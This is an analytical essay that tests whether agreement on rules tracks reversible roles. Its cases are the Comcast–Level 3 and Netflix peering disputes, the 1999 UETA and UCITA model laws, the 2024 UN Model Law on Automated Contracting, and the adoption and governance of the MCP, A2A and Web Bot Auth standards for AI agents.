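Comcast, a broadband provider, and Level 3, which carried long-distance traffic, can be compared before and after the traffic between them changed. In a letter to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Comcast (2010) wrote that Level 3 had been sending about twice as much traffic as it received, and that the two had exchanged their customers' traffic without charge. Then Level 3 won a contract to deliver Netflix's video and asked for 27 to 30 more connection ports. Comcast expected the ratio to reach about 5:1. It supplied six ports free and offered twenty more for a fee.

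Level 3 paid under protest, publicly accused Comcast of putting up a toll booth, and asked the FCC to investigate. Lyons reports that the companies did not announce a settlement until July 2013, more than two and a half years later, and kept the terms secret.

Netflix's own dispute with Comcast followed a similar course. By 2013 much of its video reached Comcast through Cogent, another long-distance carrier, and the connections between Cogent and Comcast could not handle the volume. Cogent's chief executive said Comcast refused to add capacity. Video quality fell for some Comcast customers, and in February 2014 Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection. The companies' joint announcement, which Scientific American printed, called the deal "mutually beneficial". A few weeks later Netflix described such payments as a toll and called for stronger regulation. A scorer who looked only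 at the signed contract would have rated the two companies as agreeing.

Netflix had expected to connect for free. Next TV's *Netflix: Peering Deal Was To Reverse Quality Decline* quotes Netflix's statement that it exchanged traffic with providers across the United States and abroad without either side paying. The comparison should include these arrangements as well as the disputes.

| Exchange of traffic | Recipient's chance of benefiting from free exchange | Roles | Agreement on free exchange |
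|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 and Comcast at about 2:1 | 0.33 | Reversible, barely | Agreed |
| Level 3 and Comcast at about 5:1 | 0.17 | Mixed | Not agreed |
| Netflix and Comcast, 2014 | Near 0 | Fixed | Not agreed |
| Netflix and many other providers | Near 0 | Fixed | Agreed |

The last row contradicts the prediction. A likely reason is that free exchange can save a provider money even when it only receives traffic. Nikkhah and Jordan modelled a content company that stores copies of all its material near viewers and hands it over locally. They found that a provider should accept free peering with such a company if the two connect in at least nine places, and that a limit on the traffic ratio makes no sense in that case. Comcast's policy (2026) still requires a general balance of traffic, but Comcast can waive this for networks whose connection would improve security and stability, such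 as operators of the internet's root name servers.

The table also treats the recipient as the party that bears the cost, which favors the broadband providers' side of the dispute. Providers told the regulator that a company that only sends traffic contributes nothing of value to them. Netflix argued that providers' customers had already paid for delivery when they bought internet service. If the customer who requests a film is the one who benefits, Comcast was being paid to carry the traffic and the figures in the second column are too low.

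Comcast may also have held out because it had the power to demand payment. Woodcock and Frigino argue that a dominant carrier can charge outside companies when it is the only route to many customers. Netflix also competed with Comcast's own video service. Any of these could explain why Comcast wanted payment when many other providers did not.

The timing of disputes across the industry fits the prediction better. FCC (2015) found that disputes had once been mostly between long-distance carriers and might last a few days, but were now between large broadband providers and content companies or the carriers that served them, and could last well over a year. Sprint, for example, disconnected Cogent in 2008 but restored service after two days, and the companies settled about seven weeks later. But the later disputes also involved more traffic and more money, which could have made them longer.

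### How scoring goes wrong

In the carrier surveys, 99.98% of agreements have symmetric terms. If someone concluded from this that the networks have reversible roles, and then counted their agreement as a success for the theory, the argument would be circular, because the role rating would come from the outcome it was supposed to predict.

According to Comcast, Level 3 had recently been on the receiving side of a dispute with Cogent, when it objected to companies "trying to get a free ride on someone else's network." Once it was sending more than it received, it argued the opposite. This looks like evidence against the prediction, because a company that has been on both sides should prefer a rule it could live with on either. Level 3 may have argued this way because it had just signed the Netflix contract and expected to remain a net sender. But it is easy to think of such an explanation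 after learning that a case contradicts the prediction, and nobody would have looked for one if Level 3 had been consistent.

Scorers can also leave people out. Subscribers took no part in the talks between Comcast and Netflix, although the FCC observed that such disputes harm consumers when they degrade service. With AI agents, small deployers are easy to miss. A startup founder told Mohanty that they have no forum for discussing norms, and most of the people Mohanty interviewed worked for companies, many of them large. If small deployers have nowhere to file formal objections, a search for those objections will find few from them.

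A scorer who picks convenient cases can find support for almost any theory. If roles had nothing to do with agreement, and half of all rules were agreed, about ten of every twenty cases would still fit the prediction by chance, and a scorer who reported only those ten would have a perfect record. Mohanty's list of contested issues would also be a poor source of cases, since every item is there because people disagree about it. Public disputes between carriers have the same bias, and Lyons presumes that companies settle most disputes privately.

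Silence and carrying on as before are both weak evidence of consent. After a paid contract between Deutsche Telekom and a Meta subsidiary ended, the subsidiary kept sending Facebook and Instagram traffic through Telekom's connection points but said it had not agreed to pay. In February 2026, a court in Düsseldorf ruled that the subsidiary had accepted Telekom's offer by continuing to use them. Steptoe's *What is a fair share of cost between network operators and peering partners* explains that the court considered the subsidiary's stated reservations irrelevant because it could have stopped using the connections. Murray, reporting for Reuters, put the bill at about €30 million and quoted Meta as saying that it fundamentally disagreed. The ruling may be sound contract law, but it does not show consensus, because the subsidiary objected and contested the claim in court.

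Most of these errors are harder to make if scorers rate the roles before they look up the outcomes. They should also choose the cases beforehand, using a criterion unrelated to agreement. These steps only partly work for well-known disputes, because anyone who follows the industry already knows how they ended. A better test would be to rate the roles in proposals that are still open and publish the ratings before anyone knows the result.

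A second scorer, working alone from the same description of the rule and the parties, would show how much the ratings depend on personal judgement. Woodcock and Frigino could make a similar comparison for 477,755 agreements reported by both parties, whose answers matched on every question in 98.71% of cases. Role ratings will match less often, because they require estimates as well as facts. Two scorers who picked among three labels at random would still agree a third of the time. Scorers may also agree and both be wrong if they share an assumption, such as that the sender of traffic is the one who benefits.

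A single scorer who knew many of the outcomes produced the role and agreement ratings for AI agents below. That is a reason to check the ratings case by case and to give little weight to the total.

### What ten cases can prove

Suppose a scorer rates ten cases, five with reversible roles and five with fixed roles, and finds agreement in all five reversible cases and none of the fixed ones. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this favourable if roles and agreement were unrelated. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten cases have agreement, and only one selects all five reversible cases. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/252, or about 0.004.

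If there is one exception on each side, four reversible cases and one fixed case are agreed. There are five ways to choose the reversible case without agreement and five ways to choose the fixed case with agreement, which gives 25 combinations. Adding the perfect result gives 26/252, or about 0.10, which most researchers would consider weak evidence. With two exceptions on each side, the figure is 126/252, or one half.

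The conclusion can therefore depend on a couple of disputed ratings. If a reader changes one fixed case in the perfect set from "not agreed" to "agreed", six of the ten cases are agreed and the p-value rises to 5/210, or about 0.024. If the reader also changes one reversible case from "agreed" to "not agreed", it rises to about 0.10. More cases would help a good deal. With ten cases of each kind instead of five, and the same rate of exceptions (two in ten on each side), the p-value is about 0.012.

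The test also assumes the cases are independent. Comcast appears in three of the four rows in the table above. If its power over its subscribers caused both disputes, those disputes are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Rules for AI agents will have the same problem, because a few large companies are parties to many of them.

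## Contracts made by software: two American model laws of 1999 and a UN text of 2024

At its annual meeting in July 1999, an American body of state law commissioners completed two model laws that recognised contracts made by software. Every state except New York eventually adopted one of them, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the other, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), and several states passed laws to shield their residents from it.

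The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, issued both the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) and the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) in 1999. States appoint its members, who are lawyers, and its drafts have no force until a legislature enacts them. Because the two acts had the same sponsor, came out in the same year and went to the same legislatures, they differed in fewer ways than two cases usually do. But their subjects were very different. UETA covered electronic dealings of almost every kind, while UCITA covered contracts for software, databases and online information.

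### Electronic agents in the two acts

Both acts define an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14 of UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the resulting terms. Section 206 of UCITA has nearly the same rule, but adds that a court may grant relief if the outcome resulted from fraud or electronic mistake. *Despatches from the Front* (Winn and Pullen 1999), a survey published in November 1999, gives the section 14 rule as an example of what UETA's drafters had taken out, but the final act contains it.

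The acts also treat attribution (deciding whose act an electronic message was) alike. Section 9 of UETA attributes a message to a person only if it was in fact that person's act. The other side can prove this in any way, for instance by showing that a security procedure worked, but gets no presumption in its favour, as Winn and Pullen note. In their official comment, the commissioners treat what an electronic agent does as the act of the person using it, because they regard the program as a tool. Section 213 of UCITA reaches the same result in its text, and section 107 binds anyone who selects an electronic agent to whatever the agent does.

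Section 10 of UETA protects individuals who make errors when dealing with another party's software. If a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and the store's system gives her no chance to correct the mistake, she can cancel the order. She must notify the store promptly, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. The store cannot remove this right by contract. Section 214 of UCITA gives consumers a similar defence.

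The UETA right, as worded, covers an error the individual makes. If the shopper's own AI agent orders eleven pairs of shoes, she may have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually harder to invoke.

The two acts have such similar rules on electronic agents that those rules are unlikely to explain why states widely adopted one act but not the other. The scores below are therefore for individual rule questions rather than whole acts.

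### Scoring the roles

The first question is whether a contract should bind when software made it and nobody reviewed it. A rule that it does benefits the party that wants to enforce the deal and burdens the party that wants to get out of it. A business that trades through software can expect to be in both positions, even if it only sells, because prices may move either way after an order. There are no records for calculating the odds, but a lower figure of about 0.4 between two businesses seems reasonable.

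UCITA's most contested rules concerned licences. The act made it easier to enforce standard terms that a customer found inside the box or accepted with a click. Suppose an insurer takes 200 software licences a year and grants two. It is the vendor in 2 of 202 licences, so its chance of benefiting from a rule that favours vendors is about 0.01. An ordinary consumer's chance is zero. Two software companies that license code to each other would have a much higher chance, but such companies were a small part of the market the act covered.

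| Rule question | Lowest chance of benefiting | Roles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a contract bind if software made it and nobody reviewed it? | About 0.4 between businesses | Reversible | Agreed |
| Can an individual cancel a slip that the other side's system gave no chance to correct? | Near 0 for an online store | Fixed | Agreed |
| Can a business send consumers electronic notices instead of paper ones? | Near 0 for a consumer | Fixed | Partly agreed |
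| Do standard licence terms bind a customer who sees them only after paying? | Near 0 for most customers | Fixed | Not agreed |

The agreement ratings rest partly on state legislation, which is weak evidence of consensus. The "agreed" rating in the top row also relies on the absence of recorded opposition. Winn and Pullen list objections to UCITA about its favouring vendors, its scope and its overlap with federal copyright law, but none about contracts between machines.

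The right to cancel a slip contradicts the prediction. An online store almost never benefits from it, yet the rule has spread well beyond the United States through a 2005 UN convention on electronic contracts. One likely reason is that a store can avoid most cancellations by adding a confirmation page. The store may also gain if the right makes customers more willing to buy online, which the rescue model does not count. Adoption of UETA is imperfect evidence here too, because a legislature that wanted the rest of the act got section 10 with it.

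Electronic notices are a better test because they divided people over UETA itself. Wittie and Winn (2000) report in *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA* that California was the first state to enact UETA, but only after substantial changes. Consumer advocates persuaded the state to exclude many of its laws from the act and to make it harder for businesses to deal with consumers electronically. As the prediction implies, UETA met this resistance where one side always sends the notices and the other always receives them.

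### How UCITA failed

UCITA began as a proposed Article 2B of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on which states base most of their commercial law. Changes to the Code need the approval of both the commissioners and the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and scholars. In December 1998 the Institute's council took the draft off the agenda for its next annual meeting. By April 1999 it was clear that the Institute might never approve the draft, and the commissioners announced that they would turn it into an act separate from the Code. The Institute's three members on the drafting committee stopped taking part in May, but the commissioners approved UCITA in July.

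Consumer groups thought the act too generous to the software industry. Libraries feared that licence terms would take away uses that copyright law allowed, such as lending. Large corporate software buyers, including insurers, objected to a provision that let a vendor disable a program remotely during a dispute. All these opponents were customers, which fits the role ratings.

A simple division between vendors and customers does not account for a good part of the opposition to UCITA. Film, music and publishing companies earn their money by licensing, but they fought UCITA because they thought its scope too broad and wanted their industries excluded. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society whose members include people who write software, also fought it.

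UCITA could also affect people in states that rejected it, because a vendor could specify in its licence that Virginia law applied. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont responded with "bomb-shelter" laws, which let their residents avoid such clauses.

The commissioners made 38 amendments to try to win over the critics, according to the encyclopedia entry *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. One allowed customers to criticise a product publicly, and another made terms unenforceable unless the buyer had an opportunity to review them. Internet Law Treatise's *Contracts* reports that the commissioners withdrew the act from debate in the American Bar Association's governing body in February 2003 and stopped promoting it to the states that August.

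The concessions may have failed because existing law was still better for customers than the amended act. Winn and Pullen write that both critics and supporters expected UCITA to enforce standard-form contracts more strictly than existing law did.

The commissioners and the Institute had a third project that year, a revision of Article 2 of the Code, on sales of goods. This time consumer groups supported the draft, while manufacturers and other trade groups complained that it favoured consumers. The Institute approved it in May 1999, but the commissioners withdrew it in July before a vote, because they doubted that states would enact it uniformly. Buyers and sellers had each objected to the draft that favoured the other side, as one would expect when neither side foresees changing places.

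### Other explanations for the contrast

UETA was a much shorter and more limited law than UCITA. It has 21 sections, while UCITA has 108 and, with its notes, ran to more than 300 pages. UETA's drafters meant it to be "procedural", removing obstacles to electronic records while changing the underlying law as little as possible. Whatever their roles, people have less reason to oppose a law that barely changes their rights.

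UETA was thin partly because its drafters left out questions that divided people. They considered and rejected giving extra legal weight to electronic signatures made with more secure technology. Some observers objected strongly because they wanted the act to settle the rights of the companies that certify digital signatures and of the people who rely on them, which are fixed roles. An act that avoids such questions will look both thin and reversible, so we cannot tell from UETA's success which property mattered more.

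The UN's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce separates thinness from role reversibility somewhat better. Under some conditions, Article 13 lets a business rely on a message that appears to come from a trading partner, even if someone unauthorised sent it. Most businesses both send and receive messages, so their roles are reversible. But in a note on merging its texts, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2026) acknowledges that states have not widely enacted paragraphs 3 to 6 of the article, and suggests this may be because the article allocates risk between the parties. That counts in favour of thinness and against role reversibility. The rescue model can explain the low uptake, since a rule that mostly moves an existing loss needs almost exactly even odds, but this explanation narrows the range of rules for which reversible roles should help.

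Consent explains less of the difference in how the two acts were received. Section 5 of UETA applies the act only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and someone who agrees once can refuse the next time, so people who preferred paper had little reason to object. But a court can infer agreement from the circumstances, so the section offers little protection to someone who orders online and later disputes the contract. Section 104 of UCITA also let parties choose different law. This was of little use to a consumer facing a vendor's standard form. A large insurer could have negotiated, but insurers opposed the act too.

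Eighteen states had enacted UETA and eleven more were considering it when President Clinton signed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) on 30 June 2000. E-SIGN gave electronic records and signatures legal force nationwide, but allowed states that adopted UETA's official text to replace E-SIGN's main provisions with their own. It omitted UETA's rules on attribution, mistakes and when a message counts as sent. Wittie and Winn saw these gaps as an important incentive for the remaining states to adopt UETA.

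E-SIGN therefore cannot explain adoption by the first eighteen states, although it may explain much of the uniformity among the other thirty-one. It also arose partly from disagreement, since technology and financial companies had asked Congress to act largely because they disliked the changes California had made and consumer advocates were urging elsewhere. Congress then added its own consumer protections. Before a company can replace a legally required paper notice with an electronic one, the consumer must consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates that she can open it.

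UETA's thinness probably explains most of why 49 states adopted it and only two adopted UCITA, though E-SIGN also contributed in the later years. Role reversibility better explains who objected and to which provisions.

### The UN model law on automated contracting

UNCITRAL returned to the subject after AI raised doubts about whether a contract could rest on an output that nobody had predicted. It put the topic on its work programme in 2021 and adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus on 11 July 2024. The UN General Assembly's resolution recommending it to states, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote that December. The agreement was among governments, which are not the parties the law would bind, and a government can join a consensus without intending to enact the model law.

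Like UETA, the law recognises contracts that no human reviewed. It also covers contracts written in computer code and terms that draw on changing data, such as a market price. Under Article 7, a system's actions are attributed as the parties have agreed. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this.

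UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law that this person need not be the system's operator. If a shopper buys through an agent run by a technology company, a court would look at who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the purchase. In many cases it would conclude that the person is the shopper. Any claim she has against the company falls outside the model law.

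Article 8 goes further than UETA by covering actions by the software that a party did not expect. Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders 50,000 valves from another manufacturer, but the buyer has never needed more than 500. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise in advance.

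The test of what the other side should have known can decide a case. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's trading platform. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he knew of no mistake, and held Quoine liable. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw the prices would have recognised an error. Article 8 might have helped Quoine, depending on which moment a court used to judge what B2C2 should have known.

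Businesses that trade through agents could be on either side of such an order, so if role reversibility predicts consensus, Article 8 should have been easy to agree on. Yet UNCITRAL made it optional. Some participants thought it unnecessary and feared it would interfere with national contract law and established trade practice. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to determine what a party using an automated system intended or knew, but dropped it because national requirements vary so much. Roles had little to do with either decision. Countries differed over how a new rule would fit with their existing law, and role reversibility does not remove that obstacle.

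Other omissions fit the prediction better. The law does not allocate liability, regulate the relationship between a user and the company providing the system, or require anyone to disclose how a system works, and it leaves consumer protection to other legislation. On most of these questions, providers and users have opposing interests, and they rarely switch roles. But UNCITRAL's mandate is international trade, so it might have avoided some of these questions regardless of the parties' roles.

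### Enactment and the arrival of AI agents

The UN adopted the model law easily, but countries have not been quick to enact it. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactments in 2024, and UNCITRAL (2026) lists six countries that enacted other UNCITRAL model laws in 2025 but none that enacted this one. Countries usually take longer than that to enact a new model law, so the slow start is weak evidence of disagreement.

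Mauritius is a more telling example because it legislated on the same subject in May 2026. Its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* validates contracts that automated systems form or perform without human review, and lets a person withdraw an input error. But the act takes its central term, "automated message system", from the 2005 UN convention, and has no provisions like the 2024 law's on attribution or unexpected actions. It takes effect only on a date the government proclaims.

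The newer rules may spread further through contracts than through statutes. The European Law Institute's *ELI UNCITRAL Model Contractual Terms on Digital Assistants* describes a project, due to finish in November 2026, to write standard terms for both business and consumer dealings. In July 2026 UNCITRAL instructed its staff to work with the institute and others on model terms for automated contracting, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers at the session. If the prediction is right, businesses should adopt the terms for dealings with each other more readily than consumers' representatives accept the terms for dealings with shops.

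The US model law UETA defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to include an AI agent. In their 1999 comment, the commissioners assumed that programs would keep within their preset instructions, but they anticipated that later ones might learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Recent legal writing mostly still treats AI agents as tools. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law. DeMott argues that an AI agent is an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, and is not the legal agent of either. On this view, its autonomy makes no legal difference. According to Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, digital wallets controlled by AI agents are a problem because the agents can move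 money without becoming legally responsible for what they do. Someone else has to be responsible for the transaction, and the next dispute is over who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken payment.

A Delaware proposal would depart from this approach by creating a new type of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (July 2026). Under UETA, a business that uses an agent can expect to be responsible for the agent's contracts, just as its trading partners are for theirs. If an agent could contract through a separate company with few assets, its principal might keep the gains from good deals and leave counterparties with the losses from bad ones. Two businesses that both used such companies would still have reversible roles, but a consumer and a business that used one would not.

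## Technical standards for connecting and identifying agents

Before two firms' agents can make a contract, they need a common way to exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a model to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Competing companies adopted MCP within months. A third specification, for checking whose bot is visiting a website, has moved much more slowly through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

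### One request through each protocol

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to move her Thursday meeting to Friday. The assistant contains an MCP client, and her calendar company runs an MCP server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which includes a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. One tool might move an event and need the event's identifier and new time. The assistant passes the list to its model, which outputs a request to use that tool. The assistant may ask the woman to approve the change. The client then sends the request, the server checks that she has authorised access and moves the meeting, and the model generates a confirmation for her from the result.

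Without a common format, connecting ten assistants to a hundred tool providers would take up to 1,000 separate connectors. A common format reduces this to 110 adaptations, because each company adapts its own product once.

A2A handles requests from one agent to another. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might need a quote for shipping a pallet. The freight company publishes an "agent card", a file describing what its agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. The manufacturer's agent reads the card and sends its request. The freight agent opens a task and may pause to ask for missing information, such as the pallet's weight, before returning the quote. The manufacturer's agent never sees which model or tools the freight company used.

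MCP connects an application to a tool provider. Some large firms are both. Microsoft, for example, makes Visual Studio Code, a programming application that connects to MCP servers, and also runs its own servers. But a calendar company without an assistant is always the tool provider. Under A2A, one agent requests work and the other does it. A business can easily do both, since the freight company's agent may later ask the manufacturer's agent when the pallet will be ready. If role reversibility were the main reason for agreement, A2A should have been easier to agree on than MCP.

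### How rivals came to adopt them

The record suggests the opposite. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, adopted MCP in March 2025, four months after its release, and Google announced in April that its Gemini models would support it. Google launched A2A that month with more than 50 partners, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them. In June 2025 Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August.

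Anthropic handed over MCP when the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) dates the launch to 9 December 2025. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon. In October 2026 the foundation announced that it hosted ten projects, up from three at launch (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The ten included A2A and one project each that Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba had just contributed.

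These contributions create a kind of role reversibility. OpenAI follows MCP, a tool specification that Anthropic wrote, and other developers may come to follow OpenAI's format for sending requests to models. A company that expects to lead on one standard and follow on another has reason to want fair procedures for changing both. This may help explain why rivals put their specifications under common governance, but it cannot explain why OpenAI adopted MCP, because Anthropic controlled the protocol then and for another nine months.

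A better explanation is that the companies faced a coordination problem, in which everyone cares more about having a common rule than about which rule it is. Once tool providers had built MCP servers, a rival assistant with its own format would have offered its users fewer tools. An early lead can therefore settle which format everyone uses. IBM's decision to give up its own protocol also fits this explanation.

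Tool providers gain even if they never switch roles. Infobip, which sells text messaging services to businesses, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026. In the foundation's announcement (2026), Infobip's product chief praised MCP for "eliminating manual API integration work", meaning the work of connecting its services to each customer's software.

### Members, users and people without a seat

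The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members in February 2026, 97 of them new. Membership reached 190 in May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and 247 in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). The foundation reported 305 members on 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

These figures count organisations that joined, but a company can join without using MCP or use MCP without joining. When Anthropic handed over the protocol, it counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. That is closer to a measure of use, although a server may receive hardly any requests. Support in competing products is better evidence of use. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, a jointly designed extension that lets a tool display forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Visual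 Studio Code and an open-source agent called goose shipped support for it. Use of A2A is harder to judge because businesses' agents mostly exchange messages privately.

Most but not all members are companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, joined in February. Consumer Reports, which tests products for American consumers, joined in May, the Center for Democracy & Technology in August, and Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST in October. Consumer Reports appears to be the only consumer organisation among the new members named in the four announcements, and none of them is a trade union.

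Members also have unequal influence. A committee with one representative from each of the eight Platinum members, the highest tier, reviews proposals for new projects and decides which to recommend. Gold members had one representative on the governing board in February. Any member may join the working groups on subjects such as security and identity, but Platinum and Gold members chair them. Consumer Reports, an Associate member, can therefore argue its case in the working groups but has no seat on the committee that reviews projects.

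This matters because a standard that suits firms on both sides can leave a risk with someone else. Nalley gives an example from MCP. Normally, a developer whose application needs access to people's calendars first registers with the calendar company, so the company knows which application is requesting access. MCP lets clients and servers connect without prior contact. That saves both firms the registration step but makes it easier for an attacker to trick a user into granting access.

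The woman with the Thursday meeting would bear much of the loss from such an attack. So would outsiders who approved nothing, such as colleagues whose messages were in an account she had connected. She does benefit from easier connections, which give her more tools. The firms also have some reason to protect her, because people who lose data may stop connecting tools. MCP's maintainers have proposed published identity documents for clients, trusted registries and conformance tests, but these were still proposals in February 2026, when the protocol had already spread widely. The evidence supports a rating of agreement among firms, but does not show that users or outsiders accepted the risk.

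### How a bot signs a web request

Websites have long identified a bot by the name it supplies and the IP address it connects from. Any bot can copy another's name, and copying that of Google's crawler takes about 30 seconds (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). IP addresses are unreliable because cloud companies share them among customers and reassign them.

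Web Bot Auth replaces these signals with a cryptographic signature. The company behind a shopping agent creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. When the agent requests a page from a shoe store, it adds three fields to the request: a signature made with the private key, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. The store fetches the public key, checks the signature, and keeps a copy of the key to make later checks faster.

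The store then knows little more than that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. The current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) states that a valid signature does not prove that an agent is harmless or that anyone authorised its request. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again under a new one. If the signature covers only the store's domain, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page there until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. An operator also cannot revoke a stolen key. It can remove the key from its website, but stores will accept the key until they refresh their copies.

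Several large agent operators sign at least some of their agents' requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Amazon's service for running agents, and Google, which signs only some of its agent's requests and calls its system experimental. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing around 12 October 2026, but that few of its requests carried signatures by the end of the month. On the receiving side, Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and many websites, checks signatures for its customers. Shopify and Vercel, which host online stores and websites, have also added support. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation.

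### Who would become a gatekeeper

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025 and was using signatures to verify bots by July. The IETF approved a working group on 23 October. Twelve days later, at a meeting in Montréal, participants raised so many objections that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and went back to discussing what problem the group should solve.

In the IETF (2025) minutes, Daniel Gillmor gives the example of Consumer Reports sending a bot to find out what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the store can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor feared that the overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham warned of centralisation, because established bots would build up reputations. One of the chairs, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's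 charter.

*DRAFT Charter*, an earlier version of the charter for the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, stated that the design should not introduce any new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved version, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, only commits the group to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". It also rules out work by the group on tracking bots or assigning them reputations, although websites and the networks that protect them can still do both.

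Whether gatekeepers emerge depends less on the signature than on what those networks require. Under the draft, a bot and a website need no prior relationship, but Cloudflare treats a bot as verified only after its operator has registered its keys with the company. If a few large networks adopt similar policies, a new operator will need approval from each of them to reach much of the web. Small operators have problems under the present system too. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that a bot on rented cloud servers loses its reputation whenever its IP address changes, and that another form of identification could put it on a more equal footing with bots whose operators control their own addresses.

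Eric Rescorla, who had defended anonymous browsing in Montréal, proposed an alternative with Richard Barnes of Cisco. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which an organisation called an anchor checks that an operator meets its published policy and issues a credential. The bot uses the credential to prove to a website that some anchor has approved it, without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is. The website can still limit how many requests each bot makes, but it cannot use the credential to single out, for instance, a bot that checks housing advertisements for discrimination. Tenants benefit from such a bot but take no part in the negotiation.

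Because bots would be anonymous, websites could not keep lists of individual bots to allow or block, or audit a particular bot's behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes think bots would be best served by a small number of widely accepted anchors, or by websites that agree on a few policies. A small number of anchors would have considerable power over who gets a credential, so the proposal may replace one kind of gatekeeper with another.

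The working group scheduled 40 minutes for each of the two proposals on its July 2026 agenda, according to the IETF (2026). It had been due to submit finished specifications for approval in April and operational guidance in August, but it did not adopt the signature draft as its working text until 1 September, more than ten months after its charter. In late 2026, Web Bot Auth is still a draft that the group can change, although large companies already use it.

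Only part of the delay is evidence of disagreement. The IETF works slowly even on uncontroversial subjects, and Web Bot Auth went into use within two months of Cloudflare's proposal, faster than OpenAI adopted MCP. But the reversal in Montréal and the rival proposal show people also disagreed about the substance.

### Scoring the standards

The ratings below come from the six-step procedure and cover firms and bot operators, not users. The chances of benefiting are rough estimates, because there are no public records of how often each party is on each side.

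| Rule question | Lowest chance of benefiting | Roles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should tool providers describe their tools in MCP's format? | Near 0 for a firm that only provides tools | Fixed | Agreed |
| Should a business's agent accept tasks in A2A's format? | About 0.4 between businesses | Reversible | Partly agreed |
| May a website slow down a bot that overloads it? | Near 0 for an operator without a website | Fixed | Agreed |
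| Should bots identify themselves so that websites can block them individually? | Near 0 for an operator without a website | Fixed | Partly agreed |

The table does not support the prediction. The only question with reversible roles has less agreement than two of the fixed-role questions. A reader could fairly challenge the first row, which treats the application as the party that benefits from the tool provider's work, because tool providers also benefit when a server they build brings in customers from many assistants. If both sides gain from every exchange, the chance of benefiting doesn't measure much, and role reversibility has little to explain. A2A's rating may also improve, since its two years run until April 2027.

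The last two rows are more informative because the roles are the same in both. Nottingham rated several uses of bot authentication by how controversial they seemed in the IETF's discussions. Limiting excessive traffic, auditing bots' behaviour and separating bots from people in visitor statistics caused little controversy. Controlling which bots may enter was disputed, and Nottingham expected showing bots different content without their consent to be disputed too. All of these uses involve websites on one side and bot operators on the other, so fixed roles cannot explain the difference. Operators lose little when a website limits excessive traffic, but some may go out of business if a website can block their bots.

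Role reversibility is better at predicting who supports identification. Google, Amazon and Meta run both bots and major websites, so they may gain as website owners what they lose as bot operators. The objectors in Montréal often spoke for researchers and small operators, who mostly have bots and no website that others want to visit. But Google, Amazon and Meta are also among the best-resourced companies in the world and could cope with any system that favours size. Their support is also cautious, since Google and Meta sign few requests.

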